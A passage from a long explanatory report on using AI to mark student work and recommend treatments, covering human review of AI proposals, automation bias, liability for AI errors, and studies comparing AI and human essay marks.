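| Doctors only | 400 | 0 | 600 | 640 |
| Doctors, with software for everyone else | 400 | 600 | 0 | 760 |
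| Half the doctors, with software for everyone else | 200 | 800 | 0 | 730 |

The software in this example is worse than a doctor, yet adding it helps another 120 people recover. Anyone who insists on a doctor for every patient has to explain what the other 600 should do in the meantime. This is the most persuasive argument for automation, partly because the software only has to be better than no care, not better than a good clinician.

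It also depends on the doctors staying. In the last row, the health authority has used the software as a reason to employ fewer of them. More people still recover than at the start, so the authority could truthfully announce an improvement. But 200 patients who would have seen a doctor now get worse care, and they are unlikely to be the ones who can pay for a private appointment. The authority might spend the money it saves on nurses, or on something that doesn't help patients, just as an exam board that needed fewer examiners could keep its fees the same.

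All this is a reason to judge each arrangement by what happens to particular groups of patients as well as by the total, but not a reason to deny software to the 600 who had no doctor. A health authority could publish separate recovery rates for people treated by doctors and by software, and guarantee a doctor's appointment to anyone for whom the software's treatment fails. It would need to keep employing enough doctors to meet that guarantee.

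## The middle position: the machine proposes and a person decides

A school or clinic that wants the speed of software without giving up control of its decisions can let the software propose a grade or treatment and leave the final decision to a person. This arrangement appeals to people on both sides of the argument, but whether it works depends on what that person does before approving a proposal.

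### What the person adds

Giving a person the final say seems to answer the objection that nobody can defend a machine's judgement as their own. A teacher who has read an essay and agrees with the proposed mark can defend it, and a student who thinks the mark is unfair can make her case to someone who was free to give a different one.

The person deciding may also catch mistakes, because people often know things that nobody entered into the software. A program that has only blood test results might recommend several insulin injections a day for the woman with severe arthritis, but her doctor has seen her hands and knows that she would struggle to inject herself. The doctor can also ask how the patient feels about the plan before either of them accepts it, so the patient's values can still change the outcome. Correcting a draft is also usually quicker than starting from scratch.

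Some recent experiments support this case. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which eight pathologists at one hospital diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without software, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the software and 91.7% with it. All eight improved, and they worked about 18% faster. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, some of them about treatment. They then saw a language model's answers with sources and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of that gain may have come from thinking again, since no group reconsidered the questions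 without the model.

So clinicians can perform better when they use software. Advocates of automation will want to know whether they also outperform the software working alone.

### When checking adds mistakes

A simple formula helps to answer this. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of errors that reach the student or patient is then:

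*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part counts the machine's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors that she introduces.

Suppose software marks 1,000 short answers and gets 5% of the marks wrong. A teacher checks them all, corrects 40% of the wrong marks, and mistakenly changes 4% of the correct ones. She fixes 20 of the 50 errors but changes 38 of the 950 correct marks to wrong ones, so 68 answers end up with the wrong mark. Her checking has raised the error rate from 5% to 6.8%, though having fixed 20 errors, she might reasonably feel it was worthwhile.

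| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Error rate after review | Does review help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 4% | 6.8% | No |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% | Yes |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 4.8% | Slightly |
| 20% | 40% | 4% | 15.2% | Yes |
| 1% | 40% | 4% | 4.56% | No |

Review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. When the machine is wrong 5% of the time, *c* has to be more than 19 times *f*. When it is wrong 1% of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times *f*. A reviewer who reduced errors last year may therefore add them this year, even if her own rates haven't changed, because the software has improved.

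The formula counts all errors equally, although some are worse than others. A doctor who stops one tenfold overdose and needlessly changes three skin creams has increased the number of errors but probably done more good than harm. The formula also requires each case to have a right answer. If a doctor rejects the recommended operation because her patient would hate the result, a researcher with an answer key might count that as turning a correct recommendation into an error, even though doctors are given the final say so that they can make such decisions.

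Checking only the doubtful cases may work better than checking everything. Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 answers as uncertain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. If the same teacher checks only those, she misses 18 errors and introduces about 3. Adding the 20 errors among the unflagged answers gives about 41 wrong marks, for a tenth of the checking. This depends on the software flagging the answers it is likely to have marked wrongly, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are mistaken. The other 900 students would also receive marks that no person had decided.

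### What the trials look like in the formula

The results of the dermatology and lung studies are detailed enough to calculate all three values. In the dermatology study, a physician "spoils" a correct output whenever the software is right and her final answer is wrong, usually because she kept her own mistaken answer.

| | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone: wrong | 29.2% | 16.8% |
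| Clinicians with software: wrong | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Software alone: wrong (*e*) | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Software's errors caught (*c*) | 34% | 22% |
| Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | About 10% | About 7% |

In both studies, clinicians did better with the software than on their own, but worse than if they had accepted everything it proposed. In the lung trial, the software had been right in nearly four-fifths of the cases that clinicians using it still got wrong.

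These figures show that "doctors do better with AI" is a poor argument for giving doctors the final say if the software alone would have done even better. They don't show that hospitals should remove the clinicians. The lung software's developers built it with data from the same hospital, so it might make more mistakes elsewhere. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which their system had rated its evidence as sufficient, and each question had a single best answer. Neither study included patients' preferences.

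Older research found much the same. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI, and the two together. On average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Nearly all of those systems are now obsolete, so the averages are weak evidence about current ones, but newer trials haven't overturned the general finding. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial of GPT-4 in treatment decisions and a 2026 trial of AI in diagnosis. In both, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but they did not necessarily outperform the AI alone.

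### Accepting a wrong answer

Reviewers miss a machine's errors partly because some cases are hard for everybody. The lung software was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings that pathologists made with its help. In at least 81 of those 120, the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without the software. Even if the pathologists had ignored the software, they would have got at most about a third of the 120 right.

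Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a clinician follows bad advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose because a program recommended it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt her, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared.

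*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures can't be applied to a real clinic.

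Showing people the software's sources or reasons can increase misplaced trust instead of reducing it. In the dermatology study, the physician was right at first and the software was wrong in 48 cases. When physicians thought that none of the cited sources supported the software, they kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. Still, a citation about the relevant disease can seem to support the software's answer even when it doesn't. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

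Automation bias isn't always this severe. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, though their overall performance improved. They did this no more often under a time limit, but the resulting errors were larger and they relied more on the software. That is worrying because schools and hospitals usually buy such software when their staff are short of time.

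*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that compared notes by specialists who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by specialists who didn't. The researchers found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and a classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart barely better than chance. This offers some reassurance that the specialists didn't copy the chatbot, but their notes would also look like this if they had ignored it, in which case it wasn't improving their decisions either.

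Experiments on examiners are much rarer, and the best clue comes from research on human second markers. In 1979 Roger Murphy reported that examiners who re-marked scripts gave marks closer to the originals when the originals were visible than when they had been removed. A mark proposed by software could easily have the same effect. The problem may be worse with essays, because several marks are often defensible. If anything from 12 to 16 out of 20 would be reasonable, a tired teacher who sees a proposed 13 has little reason to change it, though she might have given 15 herself. If she accepts it, the software has in effect set the mark, even though 13 is not an error.

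### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer can catch errors only if she can do the task herself, and using the software may gradually make her worse at it. The best-known evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

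A fall of six percentage points within months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study can't establish that. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so tired doctors may have missed more growths. The study covered only 19 doctors, all experienced. Spotting growths on a screen is also very different from choosing a treatment or marking an essay.

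Even so, a modest loss of skill could make review pointless. In the invented marking example, a teacher who catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct marks reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.95%. If lack of practice halves her catch rate to 20%, the rate after review is 4.95%, barely lower than with no review at all. Nobody would notice from the outside, because she would still be approving every mark.

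### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many people blamed the pilots. Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

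Giving a person the final say doesn't make them meaningfully accountable if they couldn't realistically have decided otherwise. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone and choose an action whenever it got into trouble. Depending on the group, the software allowed six, four, two or only one of the listed actions, though everyone could also reject them all. Participants with one option felt markedly less responsible for a crash, while those with two, four and six did not differ significantly. Across all groups, people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call a choice between approving the only option and doing nothing a "pseudo-choice". The participants were not professionals and no real drone crashed, but a doctor whose screen offers one prepared prescription and a button to sign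 it is in a similar position.

The single-option group also made the most accurate decisions, because the software had removed only unsafe actions. An institution that cares mainly about accuracy will therefore be tempted to reduce the person's choices until she has no decision left to be responsible for.

Clinicians have begun to worry about their own legal position. In 2024 Lawton, Morgan and Porter, with seven co-authors, warned in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that liability could fall on the doctor who used an AI system. The UK's Medical Protection Society, which helped to fund that work, repeated the warning in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). It says a doctor may face a negligence claim either for following bad advice or for rejecting advice that turns out to have been right. In one of its hypothetical cases, software recommends a higher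 dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a 69-year-old woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP agrees, and a week later she is in intensive care with a serious bleed.

Medical Protection thinks the developer should share the liability, and wants British law to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability. A developer would then have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if nobody had been careless. Current product liability law was written for physical goods and doesn't readily cover standalone software. The proposal is sensible, but the warfarin case doesn't show that the GP is blameless. A recent stomach upset is the kind of detail a doctor is supposed to weigh before approving a dose. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on how much time she had to think about it.

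The Society assists doctors who face negligence claims, so its members would benefit from the change. In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, a reply from a British law firm, Phillips (2026) argues that negligence law is already flexible enough to hold a hospital liable for buying a tool without assessing it, or a manufacturer liable for exaggerating what the tool could do. But she concedes that no body of case law yet applies these rules to medical AI, so doctors don't know what standard the courts will expect of them.

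Giving doctors the final say can also protect the software's developer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. It wants hospitals and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a particular product.

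That is fair to a doctor who couldn't have detected the fault. But the profession can't easily argue both that doctors must decide because they answer for the result and that they shouldn't have to answer for it. The two positions are consistent only if doctors answer for what they could have noticed and changed, and the developer or hospital answers for the rest.

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these systems. He found that the policies assume people can do this job, which the evidence doesn't support. He argued that such rules therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to use and let agencies and their suppliers shift the blame to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is justified and that its plan for oversight works in practice, and then submit both to public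 review.

Green establishes that an institution should have to prove that its reviewers help. Before relying on them for marking or treatment, it would have to measure how many errors they catch and how many they introduce. His criticism doesn't imply that removing the person would be better. Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong even more often without people than with them.

### What a real decision requires

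*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) names three conditions for a doctor to make her own decision when using AI. She needs enough information about the system and its output, the competence to fit that output into her decision, and the freedom to depart from it. The same conditions apply to a teacher, and the experiments suggest two more, which are having enough time and forming a judgement before seeing the machine's.

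Time is the condition institutions are most likely to neglect, because they usually buy the software to save it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. A hospital needs to know how many recommendations a doctor can check in an hour before tiredness raises her error rate, and that number will be lower for chemotherapy than for repeat prescriptions.

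A reviewer needs more than a persuasive explanation. She should know which facts the software used, how often it is wrong in similar cases, and, for a treatment, which outcomes it counted as good. If the software never received the patient's kidney results, she needs to see that before she reads its recommendation.

A person who reviews a machine's proposals has to do some of the work unaided to keep her skill, and institutions can test whether she still has it. Exam boards already check examiners with seeds, which are answers whose marks have been agreed in advance. They could attach wrong proposed marks to some of these and count how many the examiner corrects. Hospitals could run the same kind of test on past cases, so that no patient is at risk.

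The person who decides must be able to refuse the machine's proposal in practice as well as officially. If a doctor can approve a plan with one click but must write a page to reject it, she will approve some plans that she doubts. A new teacher may also hesitate to overrule software that her school has praised as more accurate than its staff. But *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that doctors have discretion only because it benefits patients. A doctor who overrules a reliable system should therefore be able to say why, which might also lead her to overrule fewer correct outputs.

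The remaining condition is that the reviewer should reach her own view first. Jen Roberts, the San Diego teacher with 180 students, already scores a paragraph before asking the software for its score. This protects her from being drawn towards the machine's number and makes it much easier to say that the final mark is her own, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. The physicians in the dermatology study answered first and still kept many wrong answers after seeing the right one, and in the 2026 diagnosis trial described in *AI Consilium*, doctors improved whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. But if the first judgement is recorded, the institution can see what each reviewer changed and whether she was right to change it.

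It also uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save. A school could save some of that time by asking teachers to mark only a random sample of essays before seeing the software's marks, along with any essay the software flags or a student disputes. If teachers only glance at the others, though, the school should tell students that the software set those marks.

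## Whether AI marks are as good as human marks

If software sets most of the marks, whether by design or because teachers only glance at its proposals, students need to know how good those marks are. Researchers usually compare AI marks with human marks for the same work, but the same results can look excellent or poor depending on how the researchers measure agreement.

### Five essays, five measures

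Suppose a lecturer and an AI system mark the same five essays out of 100. In UK universities, 70 or more is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second, 50 to 59 a lower second, 40 to 49 a Third, and anything below 40 a fail.

| Lecturer's mark | AI's mark | Gap | Lecturer's band | AI's band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | +10 | Third | Lower second |
| 55 | 58 | +3 | Lower second | Lower second |
| 62 | 62 | 0 | Upper second | Upper second |
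| 68 | 65 | −3 | Upper second | Upper second |
| 75 | 68 | −7 | First | Upper second |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same mark from the AI and the human, here one in five. This is a strict test, because few lecturers would insist on the difference between 65 and 68. Degree-band agreement is the share that both put in the same degree class, here three in five. Rank correlation compares only the order of the essays. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and here it is 1. The average gap between the two marks, regardless of which is higher, is 4.6 marks.

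This system would put two of the five students in the wrong class, yet a company could truthfully advertise that it ranks essays perfectly and that its marks are within 5 of the lecturer's on average. The AI's marks bunch in the middle, covering a range of 13 marks compared with the lecturer's 30, so the weakest essay gains 10 marks and the best loses 7.

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance, and it penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. If the bands are numbered from 1 for a fail to 5 for a First, the lecturer's are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the AI's are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The squared differences average 0.4. Comparing each of the lecturer's bands with each of the AI's, as if someone had shuffled the essays, gives an average of 1.28. Kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.28, or about 0.69, where 1 means identical bands and 0 means agreement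 no better than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement.

Kappa also depends on how much the students' work varies in quality. When it varies a lot, more disagreement is expected by chance, so the same marking errors produce a higher kappa than they would in a class where students have similar ability.

### 761 psychology essays

*AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report from OpRaise, a research project led from Cambridge, describes one of the most thorough tests of AI marking on real university work. For the test, 125 students at three universities volunteered 761 psychology essays that staff had already marked for their degrees. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives the full results.

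The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays, kept the prompt that produced the smallest errors, and tested it on the remaining 608. The table gives their results for a weighted average of the three models' marks. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, which gives large gaps more weight than a simple average would.

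| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same degree band | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average gap (marks) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Typical error (marks) | 7.3 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Typical error if every essay got the average mark | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

The last row is the spread (standard deviation) of the human marks, which is also the typical error of a marker who ignores the essays and gives them all the university's average. At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the AI did only slightly better than that, even though its prompts included the share of essays in each degree band. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because part of its error came from marking 2 to 3 marks too harshly overall, which a university could easily correct. The models could also distinguish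 good essays from bad ones to some extent, which is impossible for a marker who gives every essay the same mark. Still, an average gap of 5 marks is much less impressive than it sounds, because most human marks lie close together.

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 had the highest agreement with human marks at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, as measured by kappa. Single models gave exactly the human mark on between 10% and 32% of the essays. Supplying a university's full marking criteria helped none of the models and increased Gemini's average error by more than a mark.

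The universities supplied different kinds of essay, which makes the gap between 63% and 35% hard to interpret. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, Cambridge students wrote all their essays in invigilated exams, Manchester Metropolitan's were all coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture. The coursework included research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. Corsi and colleagues calculate that differences in the mix of marks explain only about 12% of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Among essays that lecturers had marked in the 60s, the AI was out by an average of 2.4 marks at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan. The full paper also shows that marks varied least at Nottingham, although the university's article suggests that the AI did better at Cambridge because marks varied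 least there.

The rest of the difference could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the lecturers. If lecturers at one university marked less consistently, any second marker, human or AI, would agree with them less. The researchers had only one final mark for each essay, so they couldn't check this.

### Bunching, repetition and style

At every university, every model's marks were closer together than the lecturers' marks. Essays that lecturers had marked below 50 scored 11.6 marks higher on average with the models, while Firsts scored 11.9 lower. Essays that lecturers had marked from 60 to 64 scored only 1.7 lower. When lecturers marked two essays 10 marks apart, the models typically put them 2.5 to 3 marks apart.

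None of the models improved when they were told about this tendency and asked to use the whole scale. Corsi and colleagues also tried to correct the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 to every mark Claude gave cut its average gap from 7.4 to 6.7. Stretching its marks to match the spread of the lecturers' marks improved kappa but increased the average gap to 7.6, because stretching also magnified the mistakes.

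The models usually gave an essay the same mark when they marked it again. When the researchers had them re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the identical mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The researchers used the setting that makes output most predictable, so a teacher using an ordinary chatbot may see more variation.

Repeatable marks can still be wrong. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were unrelated. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the lecturers least. If a university used a second model to check the first, the check would therefore often confirm a mistake.

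Style also mattered more in the AI's marking. The researchers measured 33 features of each essay, such as length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. Summary measures of these features, together with the student's university, accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks but only 11.1% in the human marks. OpRaise concluded in May that such features had almost no connection with human marks. The October analysis corrected this, finding that longer essays and richer vocabulary went with higher marks from both lecturers and the AI, while complex sentences went with higher marks only from the AI.

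Some of this difference is expected, because averaging three models removes some of their random variation and makes any pattern stand out, while human marks contain random error that no feature of an essay could predict. But each model alone still showed a much stronger link with style than the lecturers did. The figures therefore suggest that a student could gain marks from the AI by writing more elaborate sentences, though they don't prove that it gave style three times as much weight as the lecturers did.

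### Fifty bioscience essays

A smaller study from Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne found the same bunching in another subject. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. They selected essays with a wide range of marks. They sometimes gave the models only the essay and the criteria, and sometimes added human marks, with or without the marker's comments.

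The models' average marks looked reasonable because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Lecturers gave an average of 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher. For individual essays, the AI's overall mark ranged from 24 below the lecturer's to 21 above. On one criterion, organisation, it ranged from 37 below to 40 above.

According to the researchers' statistical model, an essay that a lecturer marked at 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one marked at 80 would get about 67. A student could hardly use such marks to find out how well she was doing, the purpose Kay and colleagues had in mind. Showing the AI models human marks and comments improved their marking only modestly and unevenly.

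Each essay had just one human marker, so some of the largest gaps may be the lecturer's error. Both models are also old now. But the bunching appeared in both subjects and in all five models, so a quirk of one product is unlikely to explain it.

### When AI agrees better than examiners do

The best evidence in favour of AI marking comes from school exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to 328 mock GCSE questions, including handwritten maths. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The researchers gave each model the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. They then compared how closely the model agreed with the examiners and how closely the examiners agreed with each other.

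| Subject | Best model | Kappa, model and examiners | Kappa, examiner and examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Software can agree with two examiners more than they agree with each other when its marks fall between theirs. If one examiner gives an essay 22 out of 40, the other gives it 28, and the software gives it 25, the examiners are 6 marks apart but the software is only 3 from each. The result therefore suggests that the best models came close to the mark the two examiners would have settled on.

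The researchers work for Medly AI, which set the mock exams and would benefit from demand for automated marking. They chose the best model in each subject after seeing the results, which slightly inflates the figures, though most of the other models also did about as well as a second examiner. English had only eight questions and 899 answers. The researchers measured agreement on each question but didn't report how many students would have got the right grade. If a model marks all of a student's answers slightly too harshly, her total could be far too low even though the kappa for each question is high.

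These results conflict with OpRaise's less than they seem to. GCSE mark schemes specify what earns a mark in more detail than most university criteria do, and Medly chose answers from the full range of attainment, which tends to raise kappa. Medly's study also had a human benchmark for the same answers, whereas Corsi and colleagues had to take theirs from older research, in which correlations between psychology markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. By that standard, the AI was as good as a human second marker at Cambridge, but elsewhere it was near or below the bottom of the range.

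Better models might explain some of the difference, but Fox and colleagues found that small, cheap models agreed with examiners about as well as large ones. They also tested the newest models of any study described here. Developers have released more models since June 2026, which may or may not have the same faults.

### Short answers, mathematics and code

AI and human marks agree most when a question has one right answer. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) includes a check of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader of 400 short factual answers. Its agreement with each of two people, measured by ordinary kappa, was at least 0.93, and was highest in mathematics. But AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, had written the answers, and the grader only had to compare each one with a correct answer, which is much easier than marking a student's half-finished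 working.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) compared GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 with a second human expert, using ten yes-or-no criteria for each answer. It reports that agreement gets worse for partly correct answers of middling quality. With long essays, AI does best on those of middling quality, so results for one kind of question are a poor guide to the other.

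In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5's marks for exam questions had a concordance of 0.81 with a human marker's. Concordance is like a correlation, but it falls if one marker is consistently harsher. Simply asking the model for a mark produced better agreement than a system the researchers had built to break marking into separate steps.

In computer science, the accuracy of AI marks depends heavily on the prompt. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) covers two exams and includes 15 downloadable models. With a neutral prompt, their average errors ranged from 2.85 to 7.49 points, while human graders differed from one another by 2.61, so the best model was nearly as close as another person. When the prompt told the models to be strict, all of them became less accurate, and Mistral-Small-24B's average error rose from 3.66 points to 26.03. A teacher who thought the marks were too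 generous could easily add such an instruction.

### Who loses marks

An AI system could be accurate on average and still be unfair to some students. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 model that he had trained on 480 marked essays. He used it to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 different first languages between them, and human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian.

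This is worrying, but it doesn't quite prove bias. With only three bands, writers in the same band can still differ in skill, so the European-language writers in the middle band may have been nearer the top of it. Comparing writers with the same precise human mark would be a stronger test, as long as the human raters weren't biased too.

The evidence on ethnicity is thinner. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave student writing to ChatGPT 3.5 with descriptions of imaginary 13- and 14-year-olds. The model tended to give lower scores when the description mentioned a low income or a struggling state school, and race also affected its scores. That model is obsolete, and an exam board could withhold such details. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) also reports racial bias in a GPT model's feedback, but the experiment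 used a single essay by a child of about eight.

Hiding a student's name and background may not be enough to prevent bias, because her writing can reveal them. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models picked up such cues from style alone. How an AI responds to complex sentences and rich vocabulary is therefore a question of fairness, since both vary with a student's education and first language. None of these studies shows that AI is more biased than human examiners. To find out, researchers would have to measure both on the same scripts.

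### Why agreement doesn't prove validity

An AI system can award marks for something other than what a test is meant to measure. *Grading with AI* (2025), a news report on an older study at the University of Georgia, describes how a model called Mixtral marked children's explanations of what heat does to particles. According to the report, if a child mentioned a rise in temperature, the model's marking treated this as evidence that she knew the particles moved faster, although she hadn't said so.

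Many children who mention temperature do understand the particles, so giving credit for the word alone would often produce the right mark. Agreement with teachers could be quite high until a child learned to use the word without understanding it. In this study, however, agreement was low. Mixtral matched human marks about a third of the time with criteria it had written itself, and just over half the time with a teacher's criteria. Shortcuts are more dangerous in a better system, because high agreement gives people less reason to look for them.

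Agreement can also be high because examiners and AI make the same mistake. If both overvalue long essays, their marks will match, and researchers who compare them will count the shared error as accuracy.

Comparing software with a single examiner can make the software look less accurate than it is, because the examiner also makes mistakes. Suppose two equally good lecturers mark the same essays, their errors are unrelated, and their marks correlate at 0.6. A flawless marker's marks would correlate with either lecturer's at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. A researcher who took one lecturer's marks as the truth would count that lecturer's errors as the flawless marker's mistakes.

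Unreliable human marks can also make bunching look worse than it is. Some very high marks are partly luck, so a second marker will tend to give those essays lower marks. If the lecturers' marks correlate at 0.6, an essay that one lecturer puts 10 marks above average will get about 6 above average from the other. The models in the psychology tests put such an essay 2.5 to 3 marks above average. Human error could explain a good part of the apparent bunching in those tests, but not all of it. A second lecturer's marks would also be about as spread out as the first's, whereas the models' marks had only 46% to 83% of the lecturers' spread.

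Williamson points out that the right evidence depends on what an exam board wants from the software. Agreement with examiners is a sensible test if the board wants to predict the marks they would have given, but it can't be the test if the board wants the software to mark better than they do, because any improvement would count as an error.

### What would settle the question for one exam

An exam board could get a clear answer for a particular exam, though it would take more work than most of these studies did. The board would need a better standard than one examiner's mark, so several senior examiners would independently mark a sample of real scripts, then discuss their differences and agree on a reference mark for each script. The AI and a separate group of ordinary examiners would then mark the same scripts. The board would have to fix the model and the prompt beforehand and use scripts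 that nobody had used to develop them.

The main comparison would be how often the AI and the ordinary examiners each gave students the reference grade. If the true rate is around 60%, a sample of 1,000 students would measure it to within about 3 percentage points, but for a group of 100 the margin would be nearly 10 points. The board would therefore need to deliberately include plenty of very weak and very strong scripts. The psychology study had only five Cambridge essays with a Third and none that failed, far too few to show how the AI marks the weakest students there.

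To pass, the AI would have to mark at least as well as the examiners overall and at both ends of the scale. It should also give similar marks to students with the same reference mark, whatever their first language or ethnicity, or at least come as close to this as the examiners do.

The board would also need to alter some scripts to test whether the AI relies on shortcuts such as length or keywords. Padding an essay or making its sentences more elaborate shouldn't raise its mark, and scrambling its argument while keeping the keywords should lower it a lot. Examiners should mark the altered scripts too, since some of the same changes may mislead them.

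If the AI passed, anyone who still objected to its marks would need a reason other than accuracy. If it gave the reference grade less often than the examiners did, or matched them only for average students, the board would have good reason not to let it set marks. Either result would apply only to that exam and that version of the model. Williamson says the evidence must be specific to each qualification, and Corsi and colleagues say an institution should repeat its tests whenever the model changes. A developer can update a model several times between one summer's exams and the next, so the board would need either a fixed version or enough examiners to test each new one.

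## Whether AI systems choose treatments as well as clinicians

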